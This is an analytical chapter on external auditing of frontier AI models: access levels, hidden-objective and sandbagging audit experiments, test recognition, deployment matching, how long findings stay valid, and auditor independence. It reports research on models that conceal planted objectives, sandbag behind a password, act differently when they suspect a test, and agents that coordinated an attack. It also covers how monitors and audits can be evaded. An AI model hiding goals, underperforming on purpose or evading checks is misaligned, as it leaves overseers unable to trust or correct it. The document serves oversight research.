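California can subpoena OpenAI's records, but most outside assessors see only what a company agrees to show them. According to Ticong's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (2026), Anthropic declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, although the two had worked together before. Companies that do allow outside assessment still have to decide what to give assessors access to.

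The table lists the main kinds of access and what each would add to a check of a hypothetical claim that a model could not break into a network without human help. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a prompt.

| Access | What it would add | Question it mainly helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | New attempts on a new practice network | Would the test have shown the danger? |
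| Visible reasoning | Whether the model got stuck, chose to refuse or suspected a test | Would the test have shown the danger? |
| Versions without safeguards | Whether the model lacks the skill or only declines to use it | Would the test have shown the danger? |
| Fine-tuning (further training) | The model's skill after it trains on worked examples of intrusions | Would the test have shown the danger? |
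| Weights and activations | Internal signs that the model is holding back; a direct comparison with the deployed model | Would the test have shown the danger? Is the tested system the one in use? |
| Training data | Whether the model practiced on similar networks or learned to hide anything | Was anything relevant left out? |
| Logs | The four crashed attempts; other versions in use | Was the figure produced as described? Is the tested system the one in use? Was anything relevant left out? |
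| Staff interviews | Why staff left out three practice networks, and whether anyone objected to the 20% threshold | Was anything relevant left out? Does the conclusion follow? |

The first five kinds of access all concern the model. An assessor with a complete copy of the model could study every number in it and still not learn that four of the company's ten attempts crashed, or that its engineers use a version that never refuses. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to code, documentation, training data, internal test results and similar material. This material also improves tests of the model. For example, an assessor who fine-tunes the model needs settings that the developer may have spent weeks or months finding.

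### Are outputs enough?

When Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, outside audits of the leading companies' private models had relied mainly on the models' outputs. The paper gives several reasons why this is not enough.

A model accepts a practically unlimited number of inputs, and testers can try only a few. If their attacks fail, they need further assumptions to draw conclusions about the inputs they didn't try.

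White-box access helps testers find attacks by letting them compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would alter the model's behavior. This search can turn up attacks that people would be unlikely to think of, including strings of apparent gibberish. Casper and colleagues also point out that filters and models are hard to study separately with only black-box access. A tester who sees a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or from a filter that the company could later remove. Fine-tuning can also bring back harmful abilities that safety training only suppressed, sometimes with a small number of examples.

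*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit requires at least black-box access. Outputs show how the system will behave in practice, testers can use the same methods on any design, and the company takes less risk than with deeper access. The paper leaves open when an audit needs more access.

The two positions are compatible because the access an assessor needs depends on the claim. Outputs from the released version are the best evidence about its refusals, because criminals will normally get only outputs too. They are weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability, since someone might steal the weights or find a way around whatever is suppressing that ability. Testers with black-box access can also use some white-box methods on other models. Casper and colleagues note that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from running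 a gradient search on an openly available model and trying the results on the private ones.

Casper and colleagues surveyed techniques but did not measure how much more an auditor finds with deeper access. Researchers have since tried to measure this by giving investigators models whose secrets the researchers already know.

### Models with planted secrets

In Anthropic's 2025 experiment, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, researchers built a model whose objective was a form of reward hacking and trained it to conceal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the objective.

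The experiment showed that auditors can uncover an aim that a model has learned to hide. It is a poor guide to how much access they need, because with only four teams and one model, it can't separate the effect of access from those of skill and luck. Even if all four teams had been equally skilled and equipped, three successes would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 19% to 99%. The experiment also included no model without a hidden aim, so it couldn't show how often auditors would raise a false alarm. The same teams couldn't repeat the test once they knew the answer.

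Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger comparison that anyone can repeat. They made 56 versions of an openly available model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviors, such as flattering users or quietly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to disclose these behaviors. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and succeeded if any of its ten guesses about the planted behavior was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

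| What the agent had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model continue raw text | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus a tool that makes the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus a tool that dictates the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a white-box tool that pushes the model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box methods, and each used a second AI model to generate varied prompts. The second of these tools solved a case that no white-box tool solved, in which a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the tool made the model write users' messages, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies.

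The honesty tool did harm because it made models report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time on these false leads. On the models that were easiest to audit, the agent still did better on average with the five white-box tools, including the honesty tool, than with chat alone (46.9% compared with 40.2%). On models trained more strongly to conceal their faults, it did slightly worse on average with the five tools than with chat alone.

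These results are evidence against the idea that deeper access automatically produces a better audit, but they don't show that auditors can do without it. Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and human specialists might make better use of activations. The planted behaviors came from narrow retraining, which may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops during ordinary training. The study's "black-box" access also included control over the format of the conversation. A company's public product may not allow this, but the company could give testers that control without revealing its weights.

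The hardest models, which the researchers had trained on examples of the behavior and penalized for confessing, are a bigger worry. The average success rate on them was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. If one model in five hid such a behavior and an auditor with that success rate never raised a false alarm, a clean audit would lower the chance that a model is hiding something only from 20% to 16.3%.

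### Models that hold back

Sandbagging can undermine claims about dangerous abilities, since a model that deliberately fails a hacking test looks safe. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from AISI, Anthropic and the research organization FAR.AI tested whether assessors could catch it.

One team prepared five models, also based on Llama 3.3 70B. Two did worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the researchers prove that the ability was still there. The other three did not hold back, but the team gave them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse a second team that had to decide which models were holding back.

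In the first phase, the investigators had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and look for signs of deception in the models' activations. They classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the two sandbaggers and wrongly flagging all three models that weren't sandbagging. Coin flips would have got 2.5 right on average. The activations correctly pointed to one sandbagger, but the other models' odd habits also caused false alarms, and the investigators didn't know which signals to trust.

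In the second phase, the assessors had 80 more person-hours and could fine-tune the models on up to 16 correct answers. They identified the sandbagger they had missed earlier, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Some models that weren't sandbagging also improved with training, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

Fine-tuning was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models were hiding it. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the sandbagging models' full performance. Recovering the ability is more useful to an assessor checking whether a model can break into networks, because the danger is the same whether the model was hiding the skill or only needed practice. The assessor should report the score after fine-tuning and does not need to determine why the model scored lower before.

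The method requires a correct example of the kind of task being tested, because training on other tasks, where the models had not been holding back, did not work. Specialists can write a worked example of an intrusion, but there may be no correct example for a weapon that doesn't exist yet. The password was also an artificial trigger, and Taylor and colleagues caution that a model with its own reasons for underperforming might be harder to correct. All the tests had clear right answers, unlike a long attack with many possible routes. The game had only one team of investigators, so it can't give reliable detection rates.

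### Tests that a model recognizes

A model that can tell tests from real use can mislead testers without failing a test on purpose. It may behave well in tests and badly in real use, in which case the results show only how it acts when it thinks someone is checking. In Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, described earlier, the model's reasoning showed signs in 52% of samples that it suspected an alignment test.

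The effect on a clean result can be calculated. Suppose testers run n trials and see no misbehavior, and the model recognizes a share q of the trials and always behaves well in those. Only n × (1 − q) trials then reveal anything about its ordinary behavior, so the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehavior rises from about 3/n to

3 ÷ [n × (1 − q)]

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on a model's failure rate is 1% if the model recognized none of them as tests, 2.1% if it recognized 52%, and 10% if it recognized 90%. These figures assume that recognized trials provide no evidence, which is pessimistic because a model that suspects a test may behave as it would have anyway.

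Access to the model's reasoning lets testers estimate q and set aside the trials in which the model voiced suspicion. It doesn't help with suspicion the model never writes down. The model's activations might reveal some of that, but the false alarms in the sandbagging game suggest that testers would have trouble interpreting activations.

Logs of real use avoid this problem because the model has no test to recognize. OpenAI's figure for how often GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in coding tasks for company staff comes from such logs. But staff logs may not reflect how the public uses a model, and customer logs raise privacy questions.

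### What companies hold back, and why

Companies have given outsiders far more access since Casper and colleagues wrote. METR has read models' reasoning, tested a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards, examined agents' transcripts at OpenAI and interviewed an Anthropic employee. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators inside the company should be able to watch models develop during training, follow the decisions about them and talk to employees. It acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what information such evaluators should get.

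The remaining limits have several justifications. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Weights are a special case because anyone who stole them could run the model without its safeguards. Customers' conversations contain private information. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds its models' architecture from METR because it fears leaks by evaluators who may also work for other companies. The company says it will generally try to share the architecture, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it.

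These are good reasons not to publish the material or let copies leave the building, but weaker reasons to stop a few supervised people from seeing it. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and people they hire to attack their networks. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's own employees may be a greater leak risk than auditors, since rivals regularly try to recruit them.

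Companies also have an interest in overstating the difficulty. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over the AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to check an AI system, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than direct access to its source code. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. The hardest disputes concern facts that are both valuable and relevant to safety, such as architecture. NDTV describes such facts as a key sticking point in negotiations between evaluators and AI companies.

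### Looking without taking anything away

The oldest way to give assessors access to sensitive material without letting it leak is to have them examine it on site. Casper and colleagues cite the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine nuclear facilities. An AI company could set up a clean room, an isolated workspace where assessors can examine the weights but can't carry anything out. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Clubic reports a similar restriction in Anthropic's arrangement with METR, where even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work.

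Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. METR, for example, works under a contract and lacks the legal powers that bank examiners have through their regulator.

Assessors can also work remotely through an interface that runs their analyses on the model without releasing its weights, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. The company has to design this interface carefully, because some intermediate results would let an assessor reconstruct the weights. Brundage and colleagues mention having an AI system summarize material that is too sensitive to show anyone outside the company. This requires a lot of trust in the summarizer, and GPT-5.6 Sol made errors when METR used it to analyze transcripts at OpenAI.

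None of these methods keeps the assessor's test questions secret. When a tester sends questions to a company's model, the company may be able to train on them. Secure enclaves are meant to protect both sides. An enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose hardware hides the data inside it, even from whoever runs the machine. In a process called attestation, the hardware signs a record of the software the enclave is running, and a checking service verifies the signature. Each side can then confirm what the enclave will do before sending it anything.

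OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the process.

1. Anthropic put a model on its own server and AISI put test questions on its own. Each also supplied a fake version in the same format.
2. A researcher wrote the test using only the fake versions, then submitted the code with rules about what could go in and come out.
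3. Staff on both sides reviewed and approved the code without seeing the other's real data.
4. The servers sent the real model and questions to the enclave in encrypted form. The enclave ran the test, sent the results to the researcher and shut down.

In this small test, Anthropic used GPT-2, an old public model, as a stand-in for its own, and AISI used five rows from a public set of biology questions. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, including 1 minute and 11 seconds of computing. If every revision of the code needed a similar approval, a tester who revised it 20 times would spend about nine hours on approvals. The researcher could also see the model's full architecture, which Anthropic would not accept for a real Claude model. Trask and colleagues warn that when many chips work together, the timing of their communications could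 leak information about the model.

The first trial with real secrets came two years later. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. The evaluators could not see the weights, and Google could not see the questions or the model's answers. OpenMined calls the model "frontier-class," but Flash-Lite is the lightweight version of a 2025 model family. Google's announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), says the method could be particularly important for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

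This arrangement makes it much harder for a company to prepare its model for the test, but a company that can't see the questions or answers also can't point out faulty questions or scoring errors. OpenAI found many of those in public benchmarks. Someone else, perhaps a second evaluator, would have to check the test. An assessor would also have to compare the model in the enclave with the one customers use, because using the enclave doesn't prove that they are the same.

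An enclave could in principle run white-box tests too, since researchers in the 2024 pilot could propose any kind of code. But both sides had to approve the code, so a company could still refuse a test it disliked. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and expects the results to inform voluntary standards. Hardware can't replace the kinds of access in the last two rows of the table, because an assessor still needs a person or a record to learn about a model the company never loaded into the enclave.

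## Scope, change over time and expired findings

An accurate report on a model tested in a secure enclave can still mislead readers, because the company may change the model's settings a week later or customers may be using a different model. Brundage and colleagues describe four common ways an accurate audit finding leads to a wrong conclusion about an AI company.

### Accurate findings, wrong conclusions

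An auditor may look only at the most visible or best-behaved system, which Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. On November 9, 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open only to verified organizations and some enterprise customers. An auditor could correctly find that Fable refuses to help with a network intrusion, but a reader who applied that finding to Mythos would be wrong.

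Configuration drift can make a finding outdated even if the model never changes. In 2025, the version of xAI's chatbot Grok on X ran with altered standing instructions in three incidents. Two were blamed on rogue employees and one on a bad update, according to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. An audit of Grok finished the day before one of these incidents would have been out of date within a day.

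Parts that are safe separately can also be dangerous together. OpenAI's agents coordinated their attack on Hugging Face through an ordinary shared store of software packages. Someone who tested a single agent, or searched the store for malicious software, would probably not have predicted this.

The last of the four errors concerns security. An auditor who examined only a company's public service would greatly underestimate the danger from theft of the model's weights. The service may check who its users are, limit how much they can ask for and watch for abuse, while the computers that store the weights are easier to break into. A thief with the weights could run the model without the company's filters and train away its refusals. Thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies, and Brundage and colleagues think there are probably many cases the public doesn't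 know about.

### Five changes after the test

Suppose the company behind the invented claim tested the model's ability with its safeguards off, a command line as its only tool and a limit of 10 million tokens. It then tested the released version's refusals. Assume both findings were correct at the time. The table shows how five later changes would affect them.

| Change | The model could not carry out an intrusion without human help | The released version refuses such requests |
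|---|---|---|
| The company adds web search | Void, since the model can look up techniques it lacked | In doubt, since text on web pages may now influence the model |
| It loosens a filter | Stands, since the test ran without filters | Void |
| It lets the model run for 100 million tokens | Void | Stands for single requests, in doubt for long sessions |
| Its engineers start using a version without safeguards | Stands, if the weights are the same | Stands, but doesn't cover the engineers |
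| It deploys a new checkpoint | Void | Void |

The internal version doesn't invalidate either finding, so it is easy to overlook. A reader who checked only whether the released product had changed since the test would be reassured, but still wouldn't know what the engineers could do with their version.

A finding that the model *could* carry out an intrusion would still hold after most of these changes. More tools and more time would only make the model more dangerous, so the company would have to retrain or restrict it before claiming the finding had expired. Findings of safety therefore need expiry conditions much more than findings of danger do.

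### Matching the tested model to the deployed one

An auditor can compare the outputs of the tested and deployed models, compare signed records of their files, or have the hardware report what it is running.

Comparing outputs is difficult because a model may answer the same question differently each time and honest providers choose different settings. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for detecting a service that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model. To use it, the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model's weights.

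1. The auditor sends the service 200 ordinary prompts and saves one answer to each.
2. For each answer, the auditor uses the copy to calculate how surprising the text is. The surprise of a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The answer's score is

   z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

If the advertised model wrote an answer, the answer's score, z, should usually be near zero and rarely above 3. Another model is more likely to choose words to which the advertised model assigns low probability, which raises z. The auditor adjusts the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, until the 200 scores balance around zero. This removes shifts that affect all the answers, such as the provider's own choice of temperature. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if the count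 exceeds a limit. To set the limit, the auditor generates answers with the advertised model under 16 to 19 legitimate setups and chooses a limit that would cause false alarms at most 5% of the time in each. In the main tests, the limit was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200.

Mei and colleagues tried this on 26 real services that appeared to be offering one of two openly available models honestly. No service had a false alarm rate above 6.9%. They then simulated dishonest services by replacing a tenth of the answers with another model's. The table gives the results for one advertised model, Qwen3.8-27B, with answers capped at 400 tokens.

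| Model that replaced it | Caught with 200 requests | Caught with 400 requests |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another developer | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller model from the same family | 99% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous release, served by a third party | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, served by its developer | 0% | 0% |

Even when a quarter of the answers came from the developer's own service for the previous release, the method caught the switch in at most 7% of audits. This is a serious weakness for safety audits, because a company that wanted to pass an audit and then deploy a riskier model would probably use a close variant of the audited one, such as a version with its refusals trained away. Mei and colleagues did not test that kind of substitute.

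The method also wouldn't detect a looser filter on hacking requests, because its prompts are ordinary conversations, code and mathematics. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could recognize prompts that look like a test and send only those to the right model. Outsiders can't use the method on Claude or GPT models unless the company lets them do the scoring with its secret weights.

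Signed records can distinguish even closely related models. During the audit, the auditor computes a hash of the weights, a short string that changes completely if any number in the file changes, and signs it. Someone can later hash the deployed file and compare the two hashes. But if the company's own staff do the later check, they could hash the audited file and run a different one.

Hardware attestation addresses that problem because the chip produces the record, not the staff. It covers only the machines that use it, so the company could still send some customers to other machines. It also won't reveal a change to a filter that runs outside the attested software.

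Another possibility is a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. Chauvin and colleagues note that one such scheme takes several minutes per proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, which is too slow for a busy service.

Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee the same behavior. Krywko describes an experiment in which Transluce gave models the same tasks but varied who appeared to be asking. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. The effects were small on average, but auditors are more likely than criminals to look like AI researchers, so they may see more cautious answers.

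### Models and training runs that outsiders can't see

*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model internally without ever releasing it. It adds that Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 appear to have been used inside the companies before their release. A test just before public release comes too late for risks that begin with internal use, such as an agent tampering with the company's own research.

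Some legal duties apply only when a company deploys a system or places it on the market, so it can be unclear whether they cover internal use. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) also argues that internal systems may change faster than public ones. Companies schedule public releases, and customers want stable versions, but staff can keep training an internal model on company data and connecting it to other systems. An auditor may therefore have no release date to trigger a new review.

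Undisclosed training runs are harder still, since an auditor can't ask about a run that nobody has mentioned. Compute accounting can rule out hidden runs above a certain size. In the earlier example, a company left 270,000 chip-days unexplained over 90 days, too few for a run of 400,000. Another 270,000 unexplained in the next 90 days would bring the total to 540,000, enough for that run if the company spread it over both periods. The auditor therefore has to carry the unexplained amount forward, and the largest run that could stay hidden grows each quarter.

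The totals also don't show what the chips were used for. A company could record a hidden training run as work for customers, so the auditor would need to check a sample of the recorded jobs. The same accounting could expose heavy undisclosed use of a finished model, such as thousands of agents working inside the company.

Brundage and colleagues point out that a company may have unexplained computing power without any deception, because it doesn't fully understand its own activities. They say an auditor should report that too. They consider compute accounting technically challenging, and expect auditors at the lower assurance levels to take the company's figures on trust.

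### How long a finding lasts

Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta released 12 models between October 7 and November 18, 2026, bringing their total for the year to 44, according to Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026). OpenAI released 14 of the 44, or one every 23 days on average, and Anthropic released 12, or one every 27 days.

Many of these were smaller, cheaper models, so the time between flagships is a fairer measure. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1 and released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 69 days later. The table assumes that a check of Fable 5.1 began on September 1 and shows how long its finding would have described Anthropic's newest Fable model.

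| Check | Time to finish | Days before Fable 5.2 replaced it |
|---|---|---|
| Ten business days, like METR's test of Opus 5.5 | 14 days | 55 |
| Six weeks, the shortest estimate for a rapid internal audit | 42 days | 27 |
| Three months, a short AAL-2 audit | 91 days | None, since the check would finish 22 days late |

Auditors could start before the release, but the final checkpoint might not exist yet. People who want an audit of whichever model is best have even less time. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took the lead on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely cited ranking, in late October and lost it to Fable 5.2 on November 9, according to *Anthropic представила Claude Fable 5.2 и Mythos 5.2* (2026).

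A finding about an older model can still be useful to people who run that model. Anthropic won't retire Fable 5.2 before November 9, 2027, according to TecAdmin. A customer who keeps using it could rely on a three-month audit for at least nine months afterward, if nothing else changed.

However, services do change without a new name. In a 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints (addresses that software uses to reach a particular model) every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, the chance that a given endpoint changes at least once during a three-month audit is 1 − e^(−0.86 ÷ 4), or about 19%.

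That estimate may not apply to the leading companies' own models, because 34 of the 37 suspected changes affected openly available models and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The estimate could also be too low, since the researchers counted only large shifts. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two said they couldn't share details and two didn't reply.

### Conditions, triggers and monitoring

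Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on and to lapse, or drop to a lower level of assurance, when one of them changes materially. For the invented claim, an auditor might write:

> This finding applies to the checkpoint we tested, with a command line as its only tool, up to 10 million tokens per attempt, and the filter settings of September 3. It lapses if any of these conditions changes.

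Each extra condition makes a finding more precise but more likely to lapse. Suppose a finding depends on five conditions, each of which changes twice a year on average, at unrelated times. If any change ends the finding, it will last about 37 days on average. If only one change in five is serious enough to end it, it will last about six months. How long a finding lasts therefore depends heavily on what counts as a serious change, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field has not agreed on a definition.

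One proposal is to match how often something is checked to how quickly it changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and incidents as they happen. Software would continuously monitor settings and behavior for changes.

Fable 5.2 shows why a new release should trigger a review. Anthropic reports that the model's safeguards block about 55% fewer legitimate requests than those on Fable 5.1. From that percentage alone, customers can't tell whether the company made its filters more accurate or loosened them and also let more harmful requests through.

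AAL-1 audits of all 44 of the year's releases would have cost $13 million to $26 million, based on Brundage and colleagues' rough estimate of $300,000 to $600,000 each. If each release had instead needed a three-month audit, about a dozen teams would have had to work all year without a break. Finding qualified auditors may be harder than finding the money. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match each role in the development team, and can't audit a role if it lacks that expertise.

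Auditors could save work by testing a company's most capable model and treating the result as an upper limit for weaker ones. This doesn't work when a new model is more capable than the one tested. For example, Fable 5.2 beat Opus 5.5 on almost every capability Anthropic tested.

Automated monitoring is much cheaper. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses prompts on which two words are almost tied as the model's first choice. At the lowest temperature a model nearly always picks its top choice, so even a tiny change to the model can break the tie. The monitor records 50 answers to each of five such prompts, then collects three new answers to each at every check and looks for a shift. Hourly checks would cost $0.52 per endpoint per year on average, at the prices of the mostly inexpensive services the researchers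 monitored. In 23 days they found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints. One provider's public log confirmed that it had redirected requests to an entirely different model.

Companies could use this kind of monitoring too. In 2025, infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's answers for weeks before Anthropic detected them, and at the peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

An alert doesn't show whether the company changed the model, its instructions or only the hardware, so someone still has to investigate. False alarms add to that work. A weekly test with a false alarm rate of 6.9%, the highest that Mei and colleagues recorded, would have a 98% chance of at least one false alarm in a year if the results were independent.

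The newest models may be the hardest to monitor from outside. The tied-word method works best when the monitor can set the temperature and see the first word the model produces. Fable 5.2 always reasons before it answers, and Anthropic tells developers not to set the temperature in their requests, so outsiders would probably need Anthropic's help to monitor it this way.

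## Independence: who chooses, pays and restricts the assessor

An assessor who needs a company's help to monitor the company's models has a reason to stay on good terms with it. The company usually has other power over the assessor. It chooses who does the work and may pay for it. It may have the right to approve the report, and it decides whether the assessor can check the next model. Any of these powers can change what the public reads, even if everyone involved is honest.

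### How honest findings bend

Suppose three honest assessors could check the invented claim that a model cannot break into a network without human help. They differ in skill, tools and how much doubt they will tolerate, so one would pass a false claim 20% of the time, another 40% and the third 60%. As before, one claim in five is false and 95% of true claims pass. If the assessor were chosen at random, 9.5% of the claims that passed would be false. If the company always chose the most lenient assessor, 13.6% would be. This could happen even if the company wasn't looking for leniency, for example because its staff preferred the assessor that asked for the fewest logs.

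An auditor's financial dependence on a company matters most in close calls. An auditor who finds four crashed runs among ten has to decide whether the error is material, and that decision is harder for someone whose payroll depends on the company's next contract. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy trader Enron and about $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year, after hiding debts that Andersen's audits had not exposed.

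An assessor that takes no money from AI companies can still be influenced by its other funders. METR relies on donations, and some of its donors, such as the Survival and Flourishing Fund, give specifically to reduce catastrophic risks. These donors may find evidence of danger more interesting than evidence of safety. However, METR has agreed three times with Anthropic's conclusions that risks were very low, which doesn't fit a simple bias toward alarm.

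When a company can remove confidential material from an assessor's report, it can remove the evidence for the report's conclusions. After four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported on November 5, 2026 that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which co-founder Sam McCandlish said was proprietary and could have helped competitors. McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. The redactions made an alarming finding harder to believe, and a skeptic complained that too much was missing.

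The hope of future access can influence even an unpaid assessor. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. They stood by their findings and said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, the report had lost nothing important to their conclusions. But they also said the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report. That concern was reasonable, since a harsher report might have meant no outside report on the next incident, but readers can't tell how much it softened this one.

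### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Heavily polluting plants there had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions, and each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers changed these arrangements for about half of the plants, picked at random.

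1. They assigned auditors to plants at random.
2. A central pool paid each auditor a fixed fee.
3. Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the repeat measurements.

Under the old rules, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that about 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (dust and soot), but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. If every reported violation was real, then of every 100 plants, 93 passed, and 52 of those were over the limit. A pass therefore lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the rule only from 59% to 56%.

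Auditors working under the new rules were 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as compliant. If that reduction applied equally to particulate matter, about 20% of passes would have been wrong. Some auditors worked under both the old and new rules at once, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. This suggests the old system's problem was its incentives more than the auditors' character or skill.

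Emissions also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average across the pollutants measured, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Plants that could no longer rely on a false report had a reason to clean up, because the state regulator could penalize them and even order them to close.

The researchers made the main changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Critics also accuse groups like METR of much less than the large, systematic misreporting found among the Gujarat auditors. The experiment is good evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid can ruin an audit, but weak evidence of how much this has affected AI assessments.

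Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Random assignment would be harder because the AI field has few qualified assessors. METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, according to CNBC (2026). Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, acknowledged in an interview that it has struggled to hire enough researchers despite its funding, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* If only two organizations can judge whether a model could automate AI research, choosing between them at random changes little.

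Repeat checks should work well for tests, because a second team can run the same test on the same saved version of a model. If the second team repeats one finding in five, chosen at random, an assessor who slanted three findings would have a 49% chance of having at least one rechecked, and one who slanted ten would have an 89% chance. Repeating a judgment, such as METR's view that the risk of sabotage was very low, would be much less conclusive, because two competent assessors can disagree.

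More truthful reports might also change companies' behavior less in AI than they did in Gujarat. No regulator has set an AI equivalent of an emissions limit, and companies publicly documented a specific response to only 25 of the 179 significant findings in the Belfer Center's study.

### Money and permission in 2026

Evaluators disagree about taking payment from AI companies. METR accepts none, and it can't take donations made by or at the direction of employees of the leading companies. *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* previously described METR as open to donations from company employees who were not senior decision-makers, provided they supplied less than half of its funding. By August 2026, METR had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. METR does use free access to companies' models, including OpenAI's credits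 for the Hugging Face investigation. It could probably now buy access to public models, but only the developer can provide an unreleased one.

Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators should receive fair payment, as they do in established industries. Anthropic is paying directly for the work of Faculty, Accenture's AI business, because it considers the work important and urgent, but it says funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

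Readers can often learn about an assessor's payment more easily than about limits on what it may publish. In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. One requires testers to submit research publications for OpenAI's written approval. Another makes the agreement's terms confidential, so a tester might need permission to disclose them. A third lifts confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but the model would probably be obsolete by then. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing these terms, and says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and accuracy.

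METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, published on June 26, 2026, opens with a note saying that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve it. In a footnote, METR says both sides informally understood the review as a check for confidential information. It says it changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result, and was free to publish anything that relied only on information that was by then public. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on nonpublic information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

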